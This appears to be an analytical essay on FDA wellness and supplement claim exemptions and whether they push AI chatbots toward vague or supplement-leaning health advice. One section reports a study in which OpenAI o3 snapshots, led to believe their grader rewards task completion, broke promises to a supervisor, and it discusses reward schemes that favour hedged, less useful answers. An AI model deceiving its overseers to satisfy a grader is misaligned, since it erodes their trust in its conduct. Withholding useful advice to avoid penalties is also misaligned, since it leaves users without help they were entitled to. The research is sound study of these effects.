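# How exemptions for low-risk wellness claims shape the health advice AI systems give

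## What counts as a wellness claim, and what drift would mean

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Whether an app counts as a device depends largely on its seller's intended purpose, which regulators infer mostly from what the seller says. An app marketed as a treatment for insomnia may need FDA review before it goes on sale, while one marketed as a way to build better sleep habits usually doesn't, even if the two do much the same thing. A wellness exemption is a rule or stated policy that leaves low-risk products promoting a healthy lifestyle outside the device requirements.

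The exemption is older than today's chatbots, but they have greatly increased the amount of advice it could cover. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine, cites OpenAI's report that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. A company answering health questions on that scale has an obvious reason to keep its product exempt from regulation. Whether the exemption also changes the advice people get is less clear.

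### The device definition and intended use

The U.S. Code defines a device broadly, as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or intended to "affect the structure or any function of the body". A device also must not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, which separates it from a drug. The words about structure and function extend the definition well beyond illness. Read literally, they would cover a rowing machine, and much of the law on wellness products consists of exceptions for such things.

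Both halves of the definition depend on intended use, the purpose the law attributes to a seller. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a federal regulation, ties the term to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. FDA can infer this intent from labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the seller distributes it, so it does not have to find out what anyone privately thought. Those circumstances can include the seller's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that appears in neither its labels nor its advertisements. However, FDA will not infer a new use solely because a firm knows that health care providers are using an authorised or exempted device in that way. This exception would not obviously help a company whose chatbot FDA has never looked at and whose users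 are the general public.

So a sentence in the terms of service denying any medical purpose is evidence of intent, but other evidence can outweigh it. Claims still matter most, since one design can usually serve several purposes and the claim specifies one of them. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026), a short note for researchers, also says that oversight depends on the intended use and the claims rather than on the object or software itself. The American boundary is in this sense claim-based, because it depends more on what people say about a product than on what the product does or how much harm it can cause.

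### The software exclusion

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes a software function intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if that purpose is "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment" of any disease or condition.

The provision does not require the software to be low-risk. Congress let FDA reverse the exclusion for some other kinds of software, such as electronic patient records and tools that support doctors' decisions, if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but it did not extend this override to wellness software. A footnote in FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) describes the override as if it covered wellness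 software, but the statutory text is clear enough that the footnote looks like a mistake. FDA does keep its power over any software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device, though an ordinary diet app seems unlikely to meet them.

Congress also provided for products that combine wellness and device functions. FDA may regulate only the device function, though its review may consider how the wellness function affects the device function. This works for an app with a step counter on one screen and a heart-rhythm detector on another. But a chatbot has a single text box, and a conversation can move from breakfast to insulin in two messages, so it is unclear where one function would end and the next begin.

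In its 2019 document, FDA interprets "unrelated" strictly. Software that mentions a disease, even if only to say that good habits help people live with it, counts as related to mitigation or prevention and so remains a device. FDA is generous with software that addresses only general health. It excludes from the device definition apps that make dietary suggestions, plan meals, suggest exercises or track a normal baby's sleeping and feeding.

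### The general wellness guidance of January 2026

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, applies to wellness products that the statute does not exclude, both hardware and software. It is guidance, so it binds neither FDA nor the public. If a product fits the policy, FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device or, if it is, whether the maker has met the rules on registration, notice before sale, labelling, manufacturing quality and injury reports. This is enforcement discretion, which means that a regulator chooses not to apply requirements it could legally apply. FDA adds that fitting the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), a law firm's summary, connects that warning to the fact that FDA will not have assessed the product.

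To qualify for the exemption, a product must present a low risk to the safety of users and other people, and its maker must intend it only for general wellness use. A product with even one medical purpose does not qualify.

General wellness use covers two categories of claim. General-health claims do not mention any disease. They concern weight, fitness, relaxation and stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function, and FDA's examples range from encouraging healthy eating to improving the flow of "qi" energy. A claim can fall in this category without proof that it is true. Disease-related wellness claims may name a chronic disease, but only to connect it with healthy habits. FDA's examples are heart disease, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The connection must be generally accepted, with support in peer-reviewed publications or in official statements from bodies such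 as the American Heart Association.

FDA comes close to requiring specific wording for disease-related wellness claims. In the list of questions at the end of the guidance, it asks whether the maker has used one of two set phrases, saying either that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or that they "may help living well with" it. FDA's online questionnaire for developers, *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle?*, explicitly places any other statement beyond the scope of the policy. A claim that a product diagnoses, treats, cures, mitigates or prevents a disease does not qualify, whatever the evidence for it.

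Products covered by the policy differ in legal status. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), software with only general-health claims is outside the device definition by statute. FDA uses enforcement discretion for software with disease-related wellness claims and for hardware with either kind of claim. It could end that discretion by revising its guidance, but changing the statutory exclusion would take an act of Congress.

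FDA's examples include one anxiety claim that falls outside its wellness policy and one that falls within it. The agency lists "helps treat an anxiety disorder" among the claims that do not qualify. The claim names a condition, so it is not a general-health claim, and "treat" is not one of the two phrasings permitted for disease-related wellness claims. FDA also describes an imaginary "Software Product V", which "tracks and records your sleep, work and exercise routine" and, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". This claim also names a condition, but the product qualifies because the claim uses a permitted phrase and rests on an accepted link between a healthy lifestyle and living well with anxiety, and the software does not touch the user's body.

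Suppose the maker of Product V deletes the last clause and says that the app helps people "manage stress". Because the claim no longer mentions a condition, the software changes from a device that FDA leaves alone to something that is not a device at all, even if its code stays the same.

The seller's wording is not the only thing that matters. Recording sleep is different from treating a disorder, everyday anxiety is different from an anxiety disorder, and FDA can use a product's design as evidence of its purpose. An app that delivered a full course of psychotherapy for panic attacks would not obviously become a wellness product by calling itself one. But coaching is allowed. Another of FDA's hypothetical products teaches breathing techniques and relaxation skills that may help people live well with migraine. A product can do much more than a diary and still much less than a course of therapy,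 and in that range the seller's wording can decide whether it counts as a wellness product.

### Low risk, and the hazard of wrong advice

FDA does not consider a product low risk, and excludes it from the policy, if it is invasive (pierces the skin or mucous membranes), is implanted, or uses a technique or technology that could endanger users or bystanders without specific regulatory controls, such as lasers or radiation. The agency also recommends checking whether it already regulates products of the same type. Its examples of products that fail the test, with their risks in parentheses, are tanning lamps (skin cancer), implants for self-image or sexual function (rupture), a skin-rejuvenating laser (burns), a neurostimulator for memory (electrical stimulation), and a sports product that draws blood from a vein (infection).

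In each of these examples, the product injures someone by acting on the body, whereas a chatbot can cause injury only by giving wrong advice that someone believes. The eClinicalMedicine editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* cites a study of four major chatbots that left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage, suggested that heartburn was likely to be benign without considering the patient's history, and recommended that infants drink water. The last of these is a general-health claim, since how to feed a healthy baby is not a question about disease.

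The third risk question, as worded, might catch advice like that, since lasers and radiation are only examples and software that gives dangerous instructions is arguably a technology that needs controls. But FDA's own illustrations suggest otherwise. One concerns software that records workouts to help maintain "good cardiovascular health". FDA acknowledges that such monitoring has risks "such as inaccuracy", but concludes that without disease claims the technology poses no safety risk that calls for specific controls. FDA is therefore using the claim to answer the risk question as well as the purpose question, although risk was supposed to be a separate condition. Another illustration concerns software that records what people eat and alerts them, their doctor or their family to "unhealthy dietary activity". FDA considers only whether the technology for recording food is dangerous, not whether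 the alerts might harm some users, such as people with eating disorders.

Developers whose software makes only general-health claims may never have to answer questions about its risks. The statute has no risk condition, and FDA's questionnaire follows the statute. A developer who answers that the software encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease learns immediately that it is likely not a device. The question about risk comes later, for software whose claims mention a disease.

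None of this means FDA has considered wrong advice and judged it harmless. The agency designed the policy around gadgets, and the 2026 changes were mainly about wearable sensors. The Congressional Research Service observes that the updated guidance "does not specifically address AI-enabled products" and that questions remain about generative AI. For generative AI products that are already medical devices, FDA is considering a framework that would weigh "how consequential an incorrect output would be", in the words of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

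### Telling a user to see a professional

FDA allows a wellness product to notify users that evaluation by a professional may be helpful when a reading falls outside the range appropriate for wellness use. The notice must not name a disease or call the reading abnormal, pathological or diagnostic. It also must not give clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations, or form part of continuing alerts for managing a disease.

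At an online town hall in February 2026, FDA officials gave a sample of acceptable wording: "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days", followed by advice to check with a doctor if this is unexpected. In their example, a wellness product may send this notice at 100 beats a minute, an accepted clinical threshold for tachycardia (an abnormally fast heart rate). But it should not show the number, mention tachycardia, or use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal.

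The guidance allows some disease-related wellness claims, but its list of disqualifying features includes references to specific diseases anywhere in the labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality. The officials resolved the conflict by saying that products in the disease-related category do not perform non-invasive sensing, so the ban applies to products that measure the body. They also said that software giving wellness recommendations based on glucose readings from a separate medical device could qualify, which is roughly what an AI health coach does.

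The most relevant terms in that list for chatbots are "user interface" and "functionality". A sensing product can lose its wellness status because of what it displays to the user, regardless of its advertising. If FDA treated conversation the same way, each answer could be evidence of intended use. The safest answer to someone with crushing chest pain names the danger and tells the person to call an ambulance, but that answer would break several of the limits on wellness notices. FDA wrote those limits for readings and ranges. The officials said that the policy on notices is not confined to sensing products, but nobody has said how it applies to free text. A cautious company might still use it as a template, which would make its chatbot's referrals vaguer.

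### The separate exemption for supplements

Dietary supplements are outside the general wellness guidance. Congress gave them their own exemption in 1994, within the U.S. Code's definition of a drug. Under this exemption, a truthful statement of the permitted kind does not by itself make a supplement a drug. A structure/function claim is a statement that a supplement supports a normal part or process of the body, without naming a disease. FDA's *Structure/Function Claims* gives the example "calcium builds strong bones". The seller can make such a claim without approval, but must have evidence for it, notify FDA within 30 days of marketing the supplement with the claim, and print a disclaimer.

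When a chatbot recommends magnesium for better sleep, both exemptions are involved. The pill's seller is responsible for the claims on the bottle, and the chatbot's developer is responsible, if at all, for the purpose of the software. Neither exemption was written with the idea that a third party would recommend supplements to individuals who have described their symptoms.

### Product drift and answer drift

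If wellness exemptions do influence AI companies, the effect could appear in their products or in their models' answers. Product drift means that companies describe or design their AI products to count as wellness products. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* argues that companies offering general-purpose assistants already do this by disclaiming medical advice in their terms of service, while consumers go on using the assistants for diagnosis and treatment. Answer drift means that a model's answers move from regulated advice, such as on medicines, towards unregulated advice, such as on supplements, diet or habits. For example, when someone asks what to do about high cholesterol, a model that might have explained statins suggests eating oats instead.

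A wellness label and a drift towards wellness advice can each occur without the other. A company may put the label on an assistant that discusses drug doses freely. Another may train a model whose advice leans heavily towards diet without ever having considered FDA.

Answer drift is the harder of the two to establish because it is a change, and measuring a change requires a baseline. A high share of lifestyle advice is weak evidence of drift, since such advice is often correct. FDA's category of disease-related wellness claims exists because healthy habits do help with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. It would be worrying if a model gave lifestyle advice when the case called for a medicine or a referral. A subtler pattern would be a model that gives directive advice (output that tells a person what to do) about supplements but only general information about drugs. The cleanest test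 would be to ask the same model the same question in two products, one sold for wellness and the other with FDA clearance, and compare the answers.

Even good evidence of answer drift would not establish its cause. At least three other explanations predict similar drift, and all of them are still hypotheses.

Companies may fear lawsuits. An injured user can sue whether or not FDA regards the product as a device, so this fear should make companies more cautious where the likely damages are higher, including with supplements that can damage the liver. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* gives some reason to doubt that the fear is strong, since it describes a "liability gap" in which consumers bear nearly all the risk of errors. The fear could still affect what companies do, because they also spend money to avoid lawsuits they would win.

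Developers may also be concerned for patients. A wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill, which is much less likely with a wrong bedtime, and that is reason enough to put a guardrail (a rule or trained habit that limits what a model says on a sensitive subject) around medicines. Guardrails meant to protect patients should be strict about dangerous practices, such as prolonged fasting or very large doses of vitamin A, and fairly relaxed about the standard dose of a common painkiller. A model that followed FDA's line would instead become careful when a disease or the word "treat" came up, and would give advice on fasting freely.

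The remaining possibility is that the lean toward wellness advice comes from training text rather than from caution. Much of the text about diet and supplements may be poor or written to sell something, and a model could learn to promote turmeric from it even without guardrails. In that case, the same lean should appear in models from developers with no American business and in models that have had no safety training. The typical fault would be false statements about supplements, while answers about medicines would be unaffected.

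These causes can act together. Fear of lawsuits will be especially hard to tell apart from fear of FDA, because a lawyer worried about either a negligence suit or device regulation would probably cut the words "diagnose" and "treat" from a draft.

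## Why a rule about claims invites rewording: the theory

A lawyer can cut "diagnose" and "treat" from a draft in a few minutes. Any substantial cost to the seller comes from losing customers who wanted a treatment. A simple model shows when the seller should accept that loss.

### The seller's choice

Suppose a health product would earn revenue R with a disease claim, and proving the claim to FDA would cost C. The seller keeps R − C. A wellness claim costs almost nothing to make, but some buyers lose interest, so the seller earns only a share s of the original revenue. The wellness claim pays better when sR is greater than R − C, which is the same as

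s > 1 − C/R.

Suppose R is $10 million, C is $4 million and s is 0.8 (all invented numbers). The disease claim leaves the seller with $6 million and the wellness claim with $8 million. Rewording earns more as long as s is above 0.6, meaning that it loses less than 40% of the revenue. With s at 0.8, the disease claim would earn more only if proof cost less than $2 million.

The model leaves a lot out. FDA review takes time and can end in refusal, which makes the disease claim less attractive. But an insurer may pay only for a product with a proven medical use, so a seller who depends on insurers has a low s.

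For a chatbot sold directly to the public, s may be close to 1, because the same model answers the same questions under either description. Someone with a rash can put the same question to a "wellness companion" as to a "dermatology assistant". If s is exactly 1, any cost of proof makes the wellness description the better choice for the seller.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a similar move under the European Union's AI Act, which treats education as a high-risk use. A company can present its system as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, and so keep the same access to schools with fewer legal duties. The paper calls this "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It concedes that there is little documentation of avoision under the Act so far, and relies partly on older cases from other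 industries. In one, Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that US environmental rules would class it as a light truck. To avoid the import tax on light trucks, it imported the cars as passenger vehicles and then removed the rear seats. A chatbot company would mostly have to change a web page rather than its product.

The exemption depends mostly, but not entirely, on a product's claims. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, a law firm's note, advises sellers to align the user experience as well as the claims with a "strictly wellness-oriented posture". *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), a summary by another firm, Cooley, lists treatment guidance and prompts for specific clinical action among the features that disqualify a product from the exemption. A company may remove such features even though it gives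 up some usefulness and s falls. According to the National Law Review, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb was among those who worried that the agency's 2022 guidance on software for clinicians would lead developers to deliberately limit their products' capabilities.

A seller who drops a disease claim may have done nothing wrong, and if the claim was unproven, the rule has worked. The problem arises when the product stays the same and buyers keep using it for the disease, as critics have long said of supplement labels.

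### Goodhart's law, thresholds and strategic classification

Economists and computer scientists have studied this kind of response for decades, and the best-known statement of it is Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 wording, in which a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. A promise to treat disease might be a fair sign that relying on a product could harm people. Once the promise triggers an expensive review, sellers of risky products have a reason to stop making it, and it becomes a worse sign.

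El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing hard on a measure stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly, with long-tailed gaps favouring the strong form. If this is applied loosely to health advice, the weak form would mean that FDA can no longer learn much about a product's risk from its wording. The strong form would mean that the boundary makes advice worse, for instance because companies delete accurate warnings that name a disease.

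The strongest evidence that real firms respond to such lines comes from research on bunching, the tendency of firms to cluster just on the cheaper side of a legal threshold. Kleven's (2016) review of this research distinguishes kinks, where the marginal cost changes, from notches, where the total cost jumps. The cost C is a notch because a single disease claim can trigger all of it.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found significant bunching around several thresholds in the value of a company's publicly traded shares, and put the total cost of the disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of the median firm's market value. *Red Tape?* (Luksic and Mittal, 2019) found bunching below every threshold in Delhi, where a firm's self-reported turnover determined how often it had to file sales-tax returns. Some of the bunching came from firms that shifted or underreported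 their turnover, which is the closest thing in this literature to rewording. The paper used a later change in the filing rules to show that the thresholds had caused the bunching. *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* used differences in both the tax rate and the reporting requirements in Finland to trace bunching to compliance costs.

Such a study is harder to run on health claims because they don't fall on a numerical scale, as turnover does. With turnover, a researcher can compare the number of firms just below a threshold with the number expected from a smooth curve. Counting the apps that claim to "support restful sleep" wouldn't show how many of them would otherwise have claimed to treat insomnia.

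Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, describes the same behaviour as a game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the two players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and Contestant sees the rule and may alter their case at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change that turns rejection into acceptance whenever it costs less than 2. The paper gives the example of a school that admits children according to the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Since books are cheap, parents respond by filling an attic with books they don't read.

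The seller's choice is a small instance of this game. By rewording, the seller gives up (1 − s)R in revenue and avoids C, so rewording pays when (1 − s)R is less than C, which is the earlier inequality rearranged. What matters for Jury is how much it costs to alter the features the rule uses. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam, where removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message, whereas an advertisement keeps much more of its purpose without the word "treat".

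The standard model assumes that everyone works out their best response. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions this assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for a large company with regulatory lawyers, but a two-person start-up may never have heard of the wellness exemption, or may be more cautious than the law requires.

### How the pull could reach a model's answers

The discussion so far covers what companies say about their products. Explaining answer drift requires another mechanism, because nobody at the company chooses each reply. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that firms replace regulated practices with adjacent, less visible ones. Training could produce the same kind of substitution in a model without anyone intending it.

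In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the score is an answer's usefulness, minus a penalty if a classifier flags the answer as medical advice. Someone with a headache asks what to take. One answer gives a dose of ibuprofen and another suggests magnesium. The numbers in this example are again invented.

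| Answer | Usefulness | Chance of a flag | Penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen dose | 0.9 | 50% | 1 | 0.9 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Magnesium tip | 0.5 | 2% | 1 | 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 |

Training would favour the magnesium tip, though it is little more than half as useful as the ibuprofen answer. This result is fairly sensitive to the numbers. Training would favour the ibuprofen answer instead if the penalty were below about 0.83, or if the classifier flagged that answer less than 42% of the time.

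OpenAI has published reward schemes of this general form. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) adds a weighted set of rule scores to an ordinary helpfulness score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) multiplies helpfulness by safety. If safety is one minus the chance of a flag, the two headache answers then score 0.45 and 0.49, so the ranking stays the same. OpenAI used this second method in GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues expect a model to turn to "indirect helpfulness", such as safe alternatives, when a direct answer would lose points. Neither paper tested medical advice. Their categories were mainly crime, sexual content, hate, self-harm and private data.

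A closer precedent is the grading rubric for "regulated advice" in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). An answer fails if it contains any specific dosage recommendation for a medical request, or tells users what they "should" or "must" do. To pass, it needs a disclaimer, conditional wording and encouragement to consult a professional. In the printed example, the classifier fails an answer partly for saying the user "must" contact the local health department.

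This rubric penalises doses, as in the headache example, but it does not itself favour supplements. "You could try ibuprofen" would pass on the same terms as "you could try magnesium", and supplements would have an advantage only if the developer's filters did not treat questions about them as medical. Otherwise the rubric favours vague answers. For example, a third answer might name ibuprofen, give no dose and refer the user to the packet or a pharmacist. With a usefulness of 0.6 and a 5% chance of being flagged, it would score 0.55, more than either of the other two.

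So the direction of any drift depends on what the grader penalises. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has annotators judge medical answers only on whether they contain advice and a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". A developer who trained a model to do well on that test would get more disclaimers, which is another form of rewording. A grading prompt in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) instead classes dangerous advice on supplements, diet and fasting as unsafe, along with dangerous doses. Such a grader should rarely flag a standard dose of ibuprofen. If it flagged both headache answers 2% of the time, the ibuprofen answer would score 0.88 and the other 0.48.

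The headache example assumes only that training reinforces whatever scored well. A model might also learn what its grader rewards and act on that knowledge elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an earlier snapshot.

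If the same thing happens with health questions, a model could extend its caution about medical advice to cases that no grader scored. This is speculative, because Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, none of which concerned health.

### Liability as a rival explanation

The main objection to all this is that fear of lawsuits could produce the same behaviour with no help from FDA. The seller's model makes the difficulty plain. Let D be the extra damages and legal costs that a seller expects if it makes a disease claim. The wellness claim now pays better when

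s > 1 − (C + D)/R.

Only the sum of C and D matters, so a seller with $4 million in review costs and no expected damages behaves the same as one with no review costs and $4 million in expected damages. The training example has the same weakness, since the model would learn the same thing whatever the developer's reason for penalising dose advice. Companies do try to reposition themselves to limit liability. Yew and colleagues cite Google's argument that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because its conduct took place on remote servers. The court declined to dismiss the case.

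FDA's rules and the threat of lawsuits both discourage confident advice on prescription doses, so answers about doses can't show which of the two is shaping a model's advice. Højmark and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a model that serves its grader and a model that serves its developers behave identically as long as the grader and the developers favor the same behavior. They solved it by setting the two in conflict. Similarly, the useful questions here are those where FDA's rules and the threat of lawsuits favor different answers.

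The most direct test is to see what happens when the rule changes but liability does not, as in Delhi. FDA's guidance of January 2026 may offer such a test, since it widened the policy for wearables. If the exemption shapes answers, AI coaches that work with wearable readings should have begun to discuss those readings more freely after that date, while answers to questions without sensor data should not have changed. If fear of lawsuits shapes answers instead, there is no particular reason for a change in January 2026. Developers replace their models so often that a before-and-after comparison alone would prove little, so a researcher would need questions that the guidance did not affect as a control. The guidance may also affect liability, which would weaken the test, because a court may treat FDA's policy as evidence of what a careful company does.

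The reverse test would come from a large court award over a chatbot's supplement advice while FDA's rules stay the same. Companies worried about lawsuits should then make their models more careful about supplements, but those worried only about device status would have no reason to.

Researchers could run other tests without waiting for events. They could ask a model about "blood pressure of 150 over 95" and about "high blood pressure, 150 over 95". The likely injury from bad advice is almost the same, so the liability explanation predicts similar answers. If the model had learned the line FDA draws, its answers would be more guarded when the question named the condition. Researchers could also compare wellness and FDA-cleared products built on the same model. The maker of the cleared product has already paid C, so the exemption explanation predicts more direct advice within the cleared use.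 A maker that mainly fears lawsuits has little reason to allow more direct advice, unless clearance also helps it in court.

The timing of a change in a model's answers is also a clue to its cause. A company can rewrite its marketing within days of a rule change, but habits that come from training usually last until the next version of the model. If the answers change on the same day as the marketing, the cause is more likely a new instruction to the existing model than new training.

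## What dietary supplements show about claim-based exemptions

American supplement sellers have worked under a claim-based boundary since 1994, which is long enough to see how they word their claims and how shoppers interpret them.

### What Congress changed in 1994

Before 1994, FDA treated a supplement with a health claim as either a drug or a food. According to the agency's *Regulations on Statements Made for Dietary Supplements* (2000), the maker of a drug had to prove it safe and effective before selling it, and the maker of a food needed FDA's authorisation for any claim about a disease. A company could make a claim about the normal working of the body without prior review only if the effect came from the product's nutritional value. So a company could say what calcium did for bones, but a similar claim for a herb with no nutritional value could lead FDA to treat the herb as an unapproved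 drug.

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 removed this risk by exempting truthful structure/function claims from the part of the drug definition that covers effects on the body. It did not change the part that covers disease.

Instead of prior review, the Act requires sellers to have their own evidence for a claim, notify FDA and include the disclaimer, which tells buyers that FDA has not assessed the claim and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent disease. The seller keeps the evidence. According to *Dietary Supplements* (2012), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, FDA cannot compel a company to hand it over. In court, FDA must prove that the claim is false or misleading.

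The Act also lets a shop use a scientific article or book chapter to help sell supplements, even one that discusses disease, without the text counting as labelling. The shop must reprint the text in full and add nothing, and the text must not be misleading or promote a particular brand. The shop must also display it away from the supplements, alongside other material that gives a balanced view. A customer can therefore read an article about garlic and cholesterol in the same shop that sells garlic supplements.

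### Where FDA drew the line

The Act did not explain how to tell a structure/function claim from a disease claim. FDA proposed a rule in 1998 and received over 235,000 submissions, many of them form letters. Nearly all comments from industry and individuals objected that the proposal was too strict, while most health professionals' groups supported it or wanted it stricter. In the final rule of January 2000, FDA allowed many more claims. In particular, it stopped treating common, mild conditions that come with natural stages of life as diseases. Its examples include hot flushes, ordinary morning sickness and mild memory problems associated with ageing.

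FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) explains the rule's ten criteria with sample wordings. The inspector general's review and Harrison (2005), an article for the supplement trade, give other samples.

| Permitted without review | Disease claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "supports the immune system" | "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" | FDA |
| "maintain cholesterol levels that are already in the normal range" | "reduces cholesterol" | FDA |
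| "mild memory loss associated with aging" | "senile dementias in the elderly" | FDA |
| "curbs appetite to help with weight loss" | "aid weight loss to treat obesity" | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| "help maintain healthy blood sugar levels" | "Helps maintain blood sugar levels in insulin dependent people" | Harrison |

Some of these differences are real. Absent-mindedness at 70 is not dementia. Under the rule, a condition linked to a natural stage of life, such as ageing or menopause, counts as a disease if it affects fewer than half of the people at that stage, or if it can cause significant or permanent harm without treatment. The cholesterol pair is harder to defend, because the permitted wording describes people whose cholesterol is already normal, and they have little reason to buy a pill for it.

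The line puzzled the industry's advisers. Nutraceuticals World's *FDA Releases Final Rule, Relaxes Scope Of Structure/Function Supplement Claims* (2000) notes that FDA would accept the words "helps maintain a healthy heart" but not a picture of a heart, because consumers associate the symbol with preventing heart disease. Harrison lists "Helps alleviate nausea associated with chemotherapy" as permissible, although chemotherapy treats a disease.

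FDA tried to prevent sellers from simply swapping words. It explains in its guide that no verb by itself determines whether a claim implies treatment, because even "support" or "maintain" can do so in some contexts. Even so, a supplement supplier's help page, *Labeling and Marketing Compliance Guideline*, lists "high-risk" phrases beside "safer" alternatives and suggests non-disease conditions to mention, such as "occasional sleeplessness" and "mild stress". The supplier correctly warns on the same page that avoiding trigger words does not guarantee compliance, but clients in a hurry will probably skip to the table of phrases.

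A court case, *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), had meanwhile opened a third route. Supplement marketers challenged FDA's refusal to authorise four claims about disease risk, including one that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of coronary heart disease. The federal appeals court in Washington held that, under the First Amendment, FDA could not ban such claims outright as potentially misleading without considering whether a disclaimer would fix the problem. FDA then began to allow "qualified health claims", which name a disease and carry a statement that the evidence is weak. The decision relies on the assumption that a disclaimer can correct the impression a claim leaves on readers.

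### What auditors found on the labels

For the 2012 review, the inspector general's staff bought 127 supplements for weight loss or immune support from shops in five cities and online. All of them made structure/function claims, 378 in total. The staff asked for the evidence behind 119 of the products. They received 1,624 documents, including a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper, which covered 72 of those products.

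About a third of the documents (557) were studies in humans, and only 2% of those had tested the product itself. The others had tested an ingredient, sometimes in another form. One company, for example, supported a green tea extract with a study of people drinking brewed tea. About 85% of the human studies lacked the randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled design that FDA regards as the gold standard. None met all four of FDA's recommendations for competent and reliable evidence, but one of the four concerns the whole body of research, which no single study can represent. The staff did not judge whether any particular claim had enough support.

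About a third of the human studies (34%) were about diseases. The inspector general questioned what the claims really implied because sellers were using disease research to support wellness wording. A more innocent explanation is that scientists run more trials on sick people than on healthy ones. Even so, some of the evidence seems not to have matched the wording of the claims.

FDA could find notification letters for only 21 of the 127 products, partly because it stored them as scanned files it could not search by keyword. In 11 of the 21 letters, the claims did not match those on the label. Nine products lacked the disclaimer, and 26 (20%) made outright disease claims, including some about influenza, herpes and HIV.

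The sample was not random, so 20% is not an estimate for the whole market. It still complicates the model in which a seller compares the cost of proof with the revenue lost by rewording, because these sellers kept the disease claim without proving it. That makes sense if they thought FDA was unlikely to notice. In Nutritional Outlook's *CRN Responds to Dietary Supplement Reports from Health and Human Services*, the president of the Council for Responsible Nutrition, the supplement industry's main trade association, says that most companies comply and criticises FDA for not acting against violations that are "easily visible and clearly illegal".

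Fish oil labels show sellers' preferences more clearly, because sellers have been allowed to make a disease claim since *Pearson*. Assadourian, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *Health Claims and Doses of Fish Oil Supplements in the US*, examined labels in a federal database. Physician's Weekly reports that 73.9% of the 2,819 products made at least one health claim, and that of those, 19.2% used a qualified health claim and 80.8% relied entirely on structure/function claims such as "promotes heart health".

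The cost of approval cannot explain this choice, since FDA already allows the qualified claim for any product that meets its terms. Sellers probably avoid it because it requires them to admit that the research is inconclusive, whereas "promotes heart health" needs only the standard disclaimer. If so, the exemption encourages sellers to make vague claims even when they could make a more informative one at little cost. However, the study covers only one point in time, so it cannot show what these labels would have looked like without the 1994 Act. The inspector general's review cannot show this either.

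### What shoppers take the words to mean

The boundary rests on the assumption that readers can tell "supports heart health" from "prevents heart attacks". Assadourian, Peterson and Navar tested this in two online surveys of 4,403 American adults (*Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, 2025). In the first, each person saw one of four labels for the same fish oil and rated how likely the product was to reduce the risk of various diseases.

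With no health claim on the label, 53.9% thought that the fish oil was likely or very likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack. The figure was 62.5% with "supports heart health" and 60.3% with the qualified claim, which names coronary heart disease. The law treats these two claims differently, but the difference between their results is well within what chance would produce. Large trials have found that fish oil supplements do not prevent cardiovascular events, so there is little evidence for the belief that they reduce heart attack risk.

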